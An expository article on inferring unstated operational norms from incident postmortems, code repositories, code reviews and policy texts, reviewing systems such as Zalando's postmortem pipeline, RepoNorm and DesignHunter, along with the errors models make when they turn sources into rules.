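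Nouioua and Nicolas use "norm" to mean what normally happens, not what somebody prescribes. In their rules, a duty to do something also creates an expectation that it will happen, and readers of a report can easily confuse the two. An extractor that borrows the formula should therefore record separately how strong the evidence is that something "had to" be done.

### The orders postmortem

The invented postmortem, in which a schema migration begun at 18:40 made checkout fail, hinted at two norms. The formula measures how much evidence supports each.

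| Candidate norm | Had to | Was able to | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the evening rush is over before migrating the orders table | Suggested by "We normally leave orders alone" | Assumed | Implied, if 18:40 falls within the rush |
| Tell the on-call lead before starting a migration | Suggested only by the fact that the writer mentions it | Assumed | Stated |

The operator also broke the norm "keep checkout working", but like "keep control of your vehicle", it is too broad to show an agent what to do differently. It would explain most incidents at an online shop. Once the table was locked, the operator may have had no way to keep checkout running, which would make the failure a derived anomaly. If the operator could have canceled the migration, another candidate norm is to cancel a migration that blocks customers.

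The two entries marked "assumed" are a weak point. The car crash program also assumes that an action was available unless the text gives a reason it wasn't. That is reasonable for a driver with working brakes, but an engineer may have started a migration at 18:40 because a disk was about to fill up. Then waiting was not a real option, and the postmortem is poor evidence for a rule that requires waiting.

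It is also unclear whether telling the on-call lead would have prevented anything. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) offers a way to separate such questions, based on the failures of a personal assistant that Wu runs. Each postmortem has to identify a *trigger* that set the incident off, an *amplifier* in the system's design that spread the damage, and a *concealer* that kept people from noticing. At the shop, the trigger was an evening migration, and the amplifier was a migration method that locks the whole table. The lead didn't know about the migration, which may have acted as a concealer by delaying the diagnosis.

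So the norm about telling the lead could be worth having even if following it would only have shortened the outage. The amplifier suggests another norm, which the writer never mentions, of using a migration method that leaves the table usable. The shop's January 2026 decision record provides for this.

After an automated update set off a major outage, engineers at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, similarly decided that they could not prevent every trigger and asked instead why the incident had been so bad. An extractor designed only to find why an incident happened will probably return the trigger and miss norms that would limit the damage from many triggers.

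The wish to wait for a quiet hour is common enough that some companies have made it a written rule, called a code freeze. The large technology company described in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) used to block all code changes during major revenue events such as the holiday season. It has since moved to managing changes by risk, because freezes waste too much developer time. Kurup and Silyutin (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, also criticize freezes at Amazon's Prime Video for stopping harmless changes along with dangerous ones. The shop's sentence about leaving orders alone could support a rule as broad as a freeze or one that covers only migrations that lock the table, and one incident isn't enough to tell which.

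### Thousands of postmortems at Zalando

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, has archived thousands of postmortems, and a careful reader needs 15 to 20 minutes for each. Kolesnikov (2025), in *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?*, describes how the company used language models to find out why its data stores kept failing. A single tool that summarized many documents at once had invented facts and lost context. Zalando therefore built a chain of stages, each with one task:

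1. **Summarization.** A model condenses each postmortem into the issue, root causes, impact, resolution and preventive actions. The prompt forbids guessing, and the model must say so when something is missing or unclear.
2. **Classification.** The model names the data stores that contributed directly to the incident, or answers "None".
3. **Analysis.** The model writes a digest of three to five sentences on what failed, what role the data store played and what made matters worse.
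4. **Patterns.** All the digests go into one prompt, and the model produces a one-page account of recurring problems.
5. **Opportunity.** Zalando uses the patterns together with the original postmortems to decide where to invest.

During development, people compared every digest with the original postmortem and voted it up or down. Later they checked a random 10 to 20% of the summaries in each batch, and they still edit the final report.

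The first versions used small models (3 to 12 billion parameters), which wrote plausible but false statements up to 40% of the time in the summarization and analysis stages. Stricter prompts and human curation brought this rate below 15%, and a larger model made it negligible, although Kolesnikov gives no exact figure. The version Kolesnikov describes uses Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and takes about 30 seconds per postmortem.

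*Surface attribution errors* proved harder to remove. In these, the model blames something because it is prominent in the text, even though it did not cause the incident. One small model made up a failure of DynamoDB, an Amazon database, because the name appeared in the title of a linked playbook. Even with Claude Sonnet 4 and prompts that included counterexamples, about 10% of attributions were wrong. Current models probably do better, but 10% is a high rate if each attribution becomes a rule, because a wrong one would constrain agents on a system that had nothing to do with the incident. At the shop, a model could make this error by forbidding all migrations because the report opens with "schema migration".

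The models also produced unacceptable analyses of incidents involving Zalando's own technology, which Kolesnikov attributes to their training on public data. They would also lack knowledge of norms, which are often more specific to an organization than its software is.

Zalando designed the pipeline to find causes, and some of its precautions would discard evidence of norms. The summarization stage removes tangential commentary, and several prompts forbid inference. The sentence "We normally leave orders alone until the evening rush is over" does not describe an issue, root cause, impact, resolution or preventive action, so a faithful summary might well omit it. A pipeline for finding norms should have the model read the original postmortem, keep every remark about what people normally do, and mark which parts of each norm are in the text and which it inferred.

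Still, one result came close to a norm. Incidents involving S3, Amazon's file storage service, consistently resulted from misconfigured deployment files, often caused by manual errors or untested changes. Zalando responded by validating infrastructure changes automatically, which in effect enforces the norm "test configuration changes before they go live". Kolesnikov says this protects the company from 25% of subsequent datastore incidents, but he does not explain the calculation, and any such figure depends on a judgment about which blocked changes would have caused an incident.

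### Approving changes with rules from incidents

*Agentic Engineering at Zalando* (Ocytko, August 2026) also describes a bot that applies lessons from incidents to new code by rating each pull request as low, medium or high risk. The team based the bot's rules on an analysis of production incidents and the usual causes of outages, and tailored them to the company's software and configuration files. A change to documentation alone is low risk. A change that breaks compatibility with older versions is medium risk, and a second person has to confirm that there is a business reason for it. A typo that breaks configuration is high risk.

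Zalando's *Tale of 'metadpata'* (2024) describes an outage that began when a pull request added a stray "p" to the field name "metadata". DNS entries, which computers use to find the company's services, disappeared across several accounts, and engineers had to restore them by hand. The useful norm to infer is that somebody must look closely at any change that could break configuration, however small. A rule against typos would add little, because everybody already knew to avoid them.

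The bot approves 33% of pull requests automatically, and their authors can merge them without waiting for a colleague. Ocytko reports that this cut the time to merge by 20 to 40% compared with all pull requests, though part of that difference may be because low-risk changes are quicker to handle. Engineers have also started splitting their work so that the safe part can go ahead while the rest waits for review. Ocytko calls the evidence for this anecdotal, but it suggests that the rules affect people's habits as well as their waiting times.

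None of these figures measures how many incidents the bot prevented or let through. A bot that approved a random third of all pull requests would also save time. Ocytko says the typo rule would have prevented the "metadpata" outage, but the team knew about that outage when it wrote the rules.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) reports how many of the code changes behind severe incidents a statistical model trained to rank changes by risk would have held back. Holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 18.7% of the incidents, 10% would have caught 27.9%, and 50% would have caught 84.6%. Random selection would have caught about 5%, 10% and 50%. A useful corresponding figure for Zalando would be the share of incident-causing changes that the bot rated as low risk, which the company could estimate by replaying past incidents.

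### Norms that did not exist before the incident

Many rules that come out of postmortems are new. Wu's assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its results to one user through chat apps. Between April and June 2026, it had 22 failures during which every automated indicator stayed green. Before fixing anything, Wu's protocol requires five steps:

1. Draw the whole chain of causes, from the first trigger to what the user saw.
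2. Identify the trigger, the amplifier and the concealer.
3. Reconstruct the timeline.
4. Explain why the conditions came together at that time and not earlier.
5. Add what follows to a rule base, for example as a new *invariant*, a condition that a program checks every day.

By the end of the study, the rule base contained 90 invariants with 827 checks. One failure began when an agent saved a note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md saying that it had finished a task. The software reserves that file name. If the file has any content, the software prompts the model to answer with a fixed code word when nothing needs attention, and another component deletes the code word before the message goes out. The user received no answers for 13 hours. Wu then added a rule barring agents' ordinary file tools from writing to files with a special meaning for the system.

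Kayser and Nouioua's formula does not fit this case well, because nobody had been following a norm against that file name for the agent to break. The rule is sensible, but it is a decision made after the incident, not a tacit norm.

A norm record should distinguish tacit norms from new ones because they need different evidence. For a tacit norm, an extractor has to find signs that people already followed and enforced it, and for a new norm, signs that the team adopted it. At Zalando, an incident stays open until engineering managers agree that the preventive actions have progressed far enough, so a closed incident is some evidence of adoption. An item under "preventive actions" that nobody carried out may show only what the team intended to do.

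Wu also found that the checks already in place before each of the first 15 incidents would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, these checks failed because nobody had thought of that kind of problem. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again. Rules drawn from incidents therefore seem to protect mainly against repeats of the same problems.

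Even that protection depends on what people do with the lesson. Wu's team once repaired a missing line of code in one place, but the lesson existed only as that code change, and two days later an automated tool made the same omission in eight other places. When Wu turned a lesson into a general rule and then into an automatic scan of the whole codebase, the mistake did not recur during the study, though the study covered only eight weeks. Separately, 67 checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

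These numbers come from one system. Wu and Claude, which helped run the system, also wrote the postmortems and classified the failures, with no independent reviewer. The study can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates the step from an incident to a rule. After each action, the agent judges whether an incident has occurred. If so, it repairs the damage and writes a rule to block similar plans in future. In the paper's example, an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, then deletes the copy and adds a rule against copying files from system directories into users' folders. This rule would also block some harmless copying.

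Detection, repair and prevention each succeeded in more than 90% of cases with three types of agent. But someone must first describe what counts as an incident, so the norm against exposing sensitive files is written down from the start, and the agent infers only which plans are likely to break it.

Security teams can also take a norm from outside the organization. In *Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis via Threat-Informed Evidence Mapping*, Oh, Yong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the logs of a simulated attack in which someone guessed passwords until one worked. The model matched the pattern to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques. It then compared the organization's password policy with a baseline drawn from published security standards, and linked each gap to log entries and policy clauses so that a person could check the finding.

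The model found that the policy allowed too many failed logins before locking an account and required password changes too rarely. The lockout limit is directly linked to the attack. More frequent password changes would have done little against an attacker who guessed the password quickly, so the second finding looks more like a surface attribution error. It concerns passwords, but probably not the cause. Oh and colleagues tested a single simulated attack and did not measure accuracy. Even a correct finding of this kind shows only what the standards recommend, not what the organization's staff expect of one another.

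### Excuses, blameless writing and hindsight

All these methods depend on what the writer chose to include. Kayser and Nouioua did not consider the drivers' self-serving accounts a real drawback, because they wanted the norms that drivers have in mind. Their reasoning is sound, though limited. The driver who met Mr. L mentioned that he had been driving slowly. He may have been exaggerating, but he probably wouldn't have mentioned it unless he expected readers to approve. Similarly, an engineer who writes "we had announced the change in the team channel" provides evidence that people are supposed to announce changes, even if the announcement came late.

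Excuses are much less reliable about who broke which norm. The analysis of that crash blames Mr. L on the other driver's word, and Mr. L might have given a different account. Writers can also leave out a norm they broke. If the engineer who ran the shop's migration had written the postmortem alone, the line about the on-call lead might be missing. At Zalando, other teams and stakeholders take part in the review, which should reveal some of these omissions, but Kolesnikov notes that root cause analyses reflect the team's assumptions and that subtle contributing factors often go unspoken.

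Blameless writing removes different information. An editor might change "Nobody had told the on-call lead" to "The on-call lead was unaware of the migration". The new sentence is accurate and kinder to the operator, but it no longer suggests that anyone had a duty to tell the lead. It would also be true if the lead had missed an alert or ignored a message. In the formula's terms, the edit weakens "did not" and removes both "had to" and the person it applied to. Those fields should stay empty until someone asks the team.

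Hindsight can lead readers to infer duties that nobody had at the time. Under one of Kayser and Nouioua's defaults, if a car was in a bend and then went out of control, the driver probably had to slow down and did not. That is often a fair inference about driving, where everyone knows that bends are dangerous. It is weaker in operations, where the person who started a migration may have had good reason to expect a lock of two seconds. Their definition of ability allows for this in principle, since it depends on what the agent could know beforehand. But postmortems are often vague about what people knew at the time, and a writer who knows the outcome can easily make the danger look more obvious than it was.

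Postmortems also cover only the occasions when something went wrong. The shop's engineers may have migrated the orders table on 40 other evenings without trouble or complaint. If so, "we normally leave orders alone" is wishful thinking. Checking this requires the deployment history.

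## Inferring unstated norms from repeated practice

Suppose the shop's deployment history lists 48 migrations of the orders table, and 45 of them ran outside the evening rush. This suggests a norm against migrating the table during the rush, but the history would look the same if the engineers simply worked mornings. If migrations of less important tables also avoid the evening, the pattern probably reflects office hours.

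Researchers call this kind of inference *norm mining*. The three evening migrations are more informative than the other 45 because they gave colleagues something to react to. For example, a colleague might have objected to one while nobody commented on the other two.

A habit and a norm both predict that nearly all migrations will avoid the evening, so the 45 regular cases barely favor either. The three exceptions drew one objection and two silences. If, for illustration, colleagues would object to half of all evening migrations under a norm but only 5% under a habit, the objection multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.5/0.05 = 10. Each silence multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Together the three exceptions multiply the odds by about 2.8, which is modest support for a norm. The silences count as evidence only if somebody noticed those migrations.

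Rejected changes and reverts are reactions too, although people also revert changes that don't work. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Django, a web framework for Python, where developers accepted a fix for duplicate database results and later reverted it because it failed on one type of database. That revert is evidence of a bug. Developers didn't give a reason that future contributors could follow until a review discussion years later, in which they compared three possible solutions.

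### Littering and tipping in simulated societies

The practice of inferring norms from reactions comes from research on simulated societies, in which simple programs called agents interact by fixed rules. Around 2010, Savarimuthu and colleagues asked how a newcomer to such a society could work out its norms by watching. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* uses the example of a park where agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter, and some agents shout at those who litter. The newcomer recognizes shouting as a *sanction*, a punishment or sign of disapproval, but doesn't know what caused it. It collects the events that came before each sanction, picks out those that occur often enough, and asks a nearby agent whether the resulting candidate is a norm.

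Obligations are harder to find, because the cause of the sanction is something that did not happen. The group's algorithm for these uses a restaurant where waiters scold some of the customers who leave no tip:

1. Separate the visits that ended in a sanction from those that did not.
2. Find what the sanctioned visits have in common. Here, the customers paid and left.
3. Among the other visits, find those that contain the same actions in the same order.
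4. See what else those visits contain. Here, the customers paid, tipped and left, so tipping becomes the candidate.

In the worked example, every such visit also included eating, so "tip after paying" and "tip after eating and paying" fit the data equally well. Counting visits could not show which rule was correct, which is one reason the newcomer has to ask.

The same comparison could test the shop's second candidate norm, that whoever starts a migration tells the on-call lead. Someone would compare migrations that drew complaints with similar ones that didn't, and check whether telling the lead made the difference. With only one complaint on record, the result would be weak evidence.

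Relying on sanctions has a drawback, because nobody is sanctioned when everyone follows a norm. An agent in the park deletes the norm when it stops seeing sanctions, and it may learn it again by breaking it and getting shouted at. Breaking a norm about a production database could do much more damage than littering.

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes an algorithm that infers norms from where other agents go and don't go, without needing to observe sanctions. This creates false positives. If two squares on a grid are forbidden and are the only way to reach a third, the algorithm concludes that the third is forbidden too. An agent inferring rules from a deployment history could make the same mistake, since a server that nobody has ever restarted may be off limits or may never have needed a restart.

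### Open-source projects as a source of norms

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes how researchers went from mining norms in simulations to mining them in real records, including legal documents and databases of events between countries. In *Towards mining norms in open source software repositories*, Savarimuthu and Dam (2014) proposed mining the public archives of software projects whose contributors come from different regions and cultures.

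*Mining Software Repositories for Social Norms*, by Dam, Savarimuthu and colleagues, examined how well three Java projects followed 15 common coding conventions. An automatic checker found 10,004 breaches in ArgoUML, 16,172 in JEdit and 147,268 in Glassfish. ArgoUML had 2,121 lines that were too long but only four "star" imports, which load a whole package at once. Dam and colleagues suggest that such differences may reflect how strictly a community enforces each convention. The raw counts can't establish this, because a program has far more lines than import statements. One would also need to know how often developers could have broken each convention.

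The same team applied a mining tool to 31,574 messages from the Python developers' mailing list and extracted 3,751 norms. One permits core developers to submit small fixes without the usual review. Another forbids public discussion of a security problem until an official channel has announced the fix. The tool searched for messages in which people voted or agreed on something, so many of these norms were probably new decisions rather than tacit norms. The team does not report how many of the 3,751 were correct.

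Avery, Dam and colleagues, in *Externalization of Software Behavior by the Mining of Norms*, looked for norms in bug reports, reasoning that people file one when something violates an expectation. Their tool picks the most promising sentence in each report, favoring words such as "should" and sentences that resemble the report's title. It classified norms with a precision of 0.73 and a coverage of 0.74. But most of what it found were requirements for programs, such as "ant should regenerate new copies" (Ant is a program for building software). An AI agent would learn little from these about how colleagues expect it to behave.

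### How RepoNorm tests a convention

RepoNorm is the system that He and colleagues built in 2026 to find norms such as Jinja's changelog requirement. The explicit channel, one of two, reads contribution guides, configuration files and automated workflows. Given the instruction "For new tests, use pytest", it records the act, the folder where tests belong, and the condition that someone is adding a new test. A separate check would catch a version of this rule that required pytest for existing tests too. The system doesn't treat a command in a single workflow as an obligation for the whole repository.

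The implicit channel infers conventions from source code, so it relies on repetition and has to guard against coincidence. Jinja's filters, which are functions that transform values in a template, show how it works:

1. **Observation.** A program indexes the code, and a language model describes what each part does. The filter `first` returns the first item of a list. If the list is empty, it returns a special "undefined" value that users can configure. The filter `random` does the same.
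2. **Hypothesis.** The model proposes that every filter that reduces a sequence to one value returns this undefined value when the sequence is empty.
3. **Population.** A query lists all the functions in the filters file, including any that might contradict the hypothesis. If there are too many to inspect, the program draws a sample by a fixed procedure.
4. **Labels.** Each inspected function supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, falls outside it or remains unclear. Five filters support it: `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`. Two contradict it, because `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list and `join` returns an empty piece of text.
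5. **Narrowing.** The model may revise the hypothesis once. It now covers only filters that select an item from their input, which excludes `sum` and `join`, and the system repeats the check.

The query addresses the problem with the Java counts by finding how many functions could have followed the convention. The system also looks for shared code. Since `min` and `max` call the same helper function, their agreement does not count as two independent pieces of support.

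Narrowing a norm is the riskiest step, because someone who redraws a rule's boundary often enough can make it fit the observed practice. Allowing only one revision reduces this risk. The new boundary in this case is also justified, because an empty list has a natural sum, zero, but no first item. A narrowed norm without such a reason deserves more suspicion.

Candidates from both channels then go through the same verification. A model judges them from the evidence without seeing the channel's overall conclusion, so that the conclusion doesn't bias its judgment. If a specific doubt remains, the system searches the version history. For the Jinja norm, it could check whether the behavior survived when developers moved a second version of the filters into the same file. The history shows that it did for `first`. Such findings can resolve or raise doubts, but history is not enough on its own to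 accept or reject a norm. The verifier may also propose one more refinement, such as adding that `last` works only on input that a program can read backwards.

Each candidate ends up with one of three statuses:

- *Accepted* means that current evidence supports the rule and its scope, and that no important question is open.
- *Review* means that the scope doesn't fit, the evidence conflicts or something necessary is missing.
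- *Rejected* means that current code refutes the core of the rule, as it would refute a rule that `sum` must return the undefined value.

RepoNorm records the strength of the Jinja norm as only "observed", because the code's behavior is the sole evidence for it. In Hart's terms, this evidence shows that people regularly follow the practice, but not that they would criticize someone who didn't, so an accepted norm may be just a habit.

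### What the norms changed

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 programming tasks from six fairly small Python projects. They compiled 160 reference norms with help from language models, without consulting RepoNorm's output. Three inexpensive models attempted every task under three conditions: without extra guidance, with documentation generated by another system, CodeWiki, and with RepoNorm's accepted norms.

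A task's compliance is the number of applicable norms the solution met, divided by the number the checks could decide. The score is the average compliance over all tasks. *Contribution norms* cover what should accompany a change, such as tests, documentation, changelog entries and consistent style. *Behavioral norms* cover what the code does, including whether older programs can still use it.

| Without guidance → with RepoNorm | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemini |
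|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution norms met | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
| Behavioral norms met | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| Tasks passing functional tests | 59.5% → 68.6% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 30.6% → 36.4% |
| Tasks passing every test and norm check | 3.3% → 8.3% | 2.5% → 5.0% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

Scores on contribution norms improved substantially for all three models. Having more text about the project does not explain this improvement, because CodeWiki's documentation raised DeepSeek's score only to 34.8% and lowered Qwen's. The gains on functional tests were not statistically significant. The best combination passed every test and norm check on only 10 of 121 tasks.

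These results are weaker evidence for inferring unstated norms. Contribution guides often spell out duties such as adding a changelog entry, so the explicit channel can find them. Conventions inferred from code, like the one about empty lists, mostly concern behavior, where the models already scored 88% to 96% and showed no clear improvement. He and colleagues did not test the two channels separately, so the inferred norms may have contributed very little.

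Preparing the norms took about nine minutes per version of a project. Across the three models, coding with the norms used about a third more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than coding without them.

### Few norms or more mistakes

The coding experiments used only the accepted norms. He and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, go through undecided candidates and accept more of them.

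| | Accepted norms only | After the automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,990 | 6,277 |
| Precision, from a sample | 86.0% | 75.2% |
| Reference norms fully covered | 35 of 160 (21.9%) | 84 of 160 (52.5%) |
| Fully or partly covered | 63 of 160 (39.4%) | 125 of 160 (78.1%) |

The drop in precision understates how much worse the additional norms are than the original ones. If the sampled rates hold for all entries, about 1,710 of the original 1,990 entries are correct, compared with about 4,720 of the 6,277 after the review. The review added roughly 3,000 correct entries and 1,280 incorrect ones, so only about 70% of the additions are correct.

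An error in any field makes the whole entry count as wrong, even if the advice would still help with a particular task. Another model, GPT-6-Astra, graded the entries. Two people regraded 140 of them and agreed with each other on 126. The model gave the same verdict as they did on 114 of those 126.

Coverage is low here largely because RepoNorm found many of the missing norms but left them out as too uncertain. Accepting more of them during the review doubled the share of reference norms with at least partial coverage. A maintainer could easily settle some of the uncertain cases on the system's web page. Nobody has measured whether coding agents do better with the larger set of norms, because the experiments used only the smaller set from before the review.

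### Evidence from code reviews

Reviewers' comments record how people reacted to a proposed change, which source code alone does not show. A reviewer objects to a particular change, often with a reason, and the final version shows whether the contributor revised it in response.

DesignHunter, a tool by Yu and colleagues, uses a language model to extract suggestions and their reasons from code review discussions, six comments at a time, leaving out procedural requests. It then finds the lines the reviewer was discussing and compares them with the final version. If the old code goes against the suggestion and the new code follows it, the tool marks the suggestion as adopted and adds the conditions under which it applies. Finally, it groups similar suggestions into "design constraints", each with a problem, one or more solutions, and example code. It keeps rejected suggestions as possible alternatives.

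DesignHunter extracted 10,885 constraints from six open-source projects. Two experienced developers examined 374 of them and judged 90.4% valid. Matching constraints to particular tasks was less reliable. Annotators kept 1,787 of the 2,458 proposed matches. These cover 495 tasks, which form a benchmark called SWE-Shield.

Seven combinations of agent and model, all from 2025 or earlier, met every applicable constraint in only 33% to 50% of cases. Passing the functional tests had almost no statistical relationship with meeting the constraints. When the researchers showed agents the relevant constraints and asked for a revision, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, but most of the models then passed fewer functional tests. Three language models decided by majority vote whether a patch met a constraint. They matched human judgments about 81% of the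 time, so small differences in the results are unreliable.

A reviewer's suggestion that a contributor adopts is better evidence of a norm than a repeated pattern, but contributors also accept suggestions just to get their changes merged. One reviewer's taste can then be mistaken for a project standard. DesignHunter can make this mistake because it may base a constraint on a single suggestion. An extractor could require the same objection from at least two reviewers, but it would then miss norms that only one specialist knows how to enforce.

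Yu and colleagues also noticed that some changes accepted by maintainers did not fully follow the relevant constraints. They see this as a shortcoming of the changes, but it could equally mean that the constraint was only a recommendation, which maintainers drop when something else matters more. An accepted breach, like the two evening migrations that nobody commented on, should count as evidence against the norm, or at least lower its strength.

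*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of hidden norms by extracting only what reviewers explicitly request. For example, a reviewer of Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, objected that a new feature would change a public interface and break existing programs. Tests can check separately whether the feature works and whether the old interface is preserved. The benchmark has 303 tasks based on such requests. Of 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 violated the reviewer's constraint, even though the task included it.

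The project's filters remove requests about naming, formatting and workflow, where a team's customs often go unwritten. The researchers also transfer each constraint to a different repository and build a new task around it. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents obey a realistic request, but it provides no evidence that the second repository's maintainers would make that request.

### Norms with a checkable reason

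Meta (2026) looked for unwritten knowledge in one of its data pipelines, which has more than 4,100 files. It split the work among more than 50 specialized AI tasks. For each module, an agent answered five questions: what the module configures, how people usually change it, which hidden patterns make a build fail, what other modules it depends on, and what unwritten knowledge is "buried in code comments". This produced 59 short guides and revealed more than 50 patterns that are not obvious from the code.

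One pattern is that engineers must never remove certain values marked "deprecated", because other parts of the system still need them to read data correctly. An agent that followed the ordinary good practice of removing deprecated values would cause damage. In another case, two configuration modes use different field names for the same operation, and confusing them produces wrong output without an error message.

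Neither norm depends on how often people follow it or whether anyone complains. An engineer can test what happens without the value, and the result shows why nobody should remove it. Such norms are probably the safest to infer. The method works less well for social expectations, such as telling the on-call lead, because the software keeps running even if nobody sends the message.

Meta reports no precision for its patterns. In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with the guides made about 40% fewer tool calls, which shows that they searched less but not that they made fewer mistakes. Other AI agents scored the quality of the guides, and Meta's claim of "zero hallucinations" refers only to file paths. Some of the knowledge in the guides probably already existed in fragments that few people read, since agents look in code comments to answer one of the five questions, although Meta states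 that none of it had been written down before.

### When the habit is unsafe

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers repeatedly found problems with the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they applied fixes, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*, in which departures from a safety standard gradually become part of how an organization works. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, describes a culture in which people played down or dismissed unwelcome test results. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan as writing that engineers and managers together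 arrived at a view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

A system that inferred norms from NASA's records might well have concluded that seal problems were no reason to stop a launch. The records would have shown a stable practice of launching despite them, and each safe return would have counted as further support, although it did nothing to make the next launch safer.

Reactions are less helpful for inferring norms where poor practice has become normal, because people stop objecting. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study in hospitals, describes a clinician who at first found it odd that staff could obtain blood for transfusion through a looser process than elsewhere, but came to accept it as the way things worked. Many interviewees were unsure about raising a concern when everyone around them treated the problem as normal.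 *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* adds that poor practice is especially likely to become normal when it leads to no adverse events. Avery and colleagues describe something similar in open-source projects, where people who see a breach and mistake it for correct practice then copy it.

Evidence of how people react can therefore take a miner from "people do this" to "people here expect this of one another". Concluding that "an agent ought to do this" also requires a reason, or a decision by someone responsible for the system. More observation cannot replace either, because a team can sincerely expect its members to do something dangerous, and that norm may still meet both of Hart's conditions.

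Some evidence of drift survives in the records. One warning sign is early objections that stopped even though nobody fixed the problem. Another is a written procedure that nobody follows, though the procedure itself may be out of date. Newcomers' questions deserve extra weight even when there are few of them, because newcomers are the most likely to find a drifted practice strange.

It makes sense to require more evidence for a norm that relaxes a safeguard than for one that adds a restriction, and to have the system's owner approve the relaxation. If a miner wrongly infers that nobody may migrate the orders table in the evening, an engineer will probably notice the false block and complain. If it infers from ten lucky evenings that there is no need to wait, an agent may lock the table during the rush.

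AI agents can also reinforce a mistaken norm by following it. Meta is exploring whether its periodic updates could detect new unwritten knowledge in recent reviews and code changes. If agents wrote many of those changes under guidance from an earlier round of mining, the changes would look like new evidence for the same norm. A mining system should at least record which changes came from agents and exclude them when it counts how many people follow a convention.

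## How a correct source becomes a wrong rule

A system that mined NASA's launch records might have accurately recovered a bad norm, but someone can also extract a wrong rule from a correct document. Some of these errors are *misreadings*, in which the rule distorts what a sentence states. A careful person can find them by comparing the two. Others are *overgeneralizations*, in which the rule fits everything in the source but also covers cases for which the source offers no evidence. Rereading the source won't expose these errors, because nothing in it contradicts the rule.

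### Six misreadings

The pairs below are invented for the online shop.

| Original sentence | Wrong rule | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Large exports are best left until the morning." | Large exports must run in the morning. | A recommendation became a requirement |
| "Don't restart the replica unless its lag passes 30 seconds." | Never restart the replica. | The exception disappeared |
| "Don't restart the replica just because the dashboard is red." | If the dashboard is red, don't restart the replica. | The "don't" applied to the reason, not to the restart |
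| "Restart the replica, and page the database owner if the lag returns." | If the lag returns, restart the replica and page the database owner. | The condition spread to both acts |
| "The replica copies the main database. If it falls behind, restart it." | If the replica falls behind, restart the main database. | The last "it" picked up the wrong system |
| "The nightly job restarts the replica at 02:00." | Restart the replica at 02:00. | A description became a command |

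A rule's strength is often lost because the record has no field for it. If a form offers only "required" and "forbidden", an extractor has to put "best left until the morning" under one of them. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a pipeline that turns policies into rules, reports a recurring failure in which coarse fields blur the distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall". The pipeline also sometimes drops qualifiers, or assigns a rule the wrong scope when the words that define it are elsewhere in the document.

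Extraction can also reverse an exception. Haque and Singh gave ChatGPT a contract clause that bars a company called VS from referring work to other providers unless a second company, PPD, declines it. ChatGPT recorded PPD's refusal as the condition that triggers the ban. Read literally, this record bars VS from going elsewhere when PPD declines the work, which is when the clause allows it. Haque and Singh discuss other errors in the record but not this one, so even people looking for mistakes can miss it.

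Newer models still make similar errors. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested models on translating requirements into a logic for describing events over time. One requirement allowed manual override except under two special conditions, and several models reversed the if-then. For the shop, the correct form might be "if it is the evening rush, nobody migrates orders". The reversed form is "if nobody migrates orders, it is the evening rush". A migration at 18:40 satisfies the reversed rule, while a quiet night with no migrations breaks it. People make this mistake too. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) takes its category of reversed conditions from a 2008 analysis of students' 604,000 faulty translations into logic.

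A model may still misapply an exception that the record preserves. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark in which models judge conversations against written policies, exceptions became the main source of error for most models once the policies contained them. Models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the context showed that it didn't apply.

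Some sentences have two legitimate readings. "The on-call engineer and the database owner may approve a migration" could mean that either can approve it alone or that both must agree. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) required models to give both readings of sentences like this. Even after training on the task, the models most often merged the two readings into one formula or returned only one.

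### How often models misread

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, provide one of the few counts by type of error. They had Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for two consumer graphics cards, convert 714 policy sentences into structured rules. The sentences came from requirements documents, such as those for a health-record system and a course-registration system. The model made errors on 31 of them:

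- In 18, it recorded a stated permission or duty only as a fact about what belongs to what.
- In 7, it gave a duty the wrong trigger.
- In 4, it dropped a condition.
- In 1, it named the wrong object.
- The last came from an empty sentence.

The most common error was therefore to miss a rule, not to invent one. For example, "The LHCP is presented with a list of other appointments" gives a health professional permission to see the list, but a record might describe the list only as part of the system. However, all 714 sentences came from a set already selected as policy, so the model had few chances to mistake a description for a command. It would have many more with a postmortem, which consists mostly of description.

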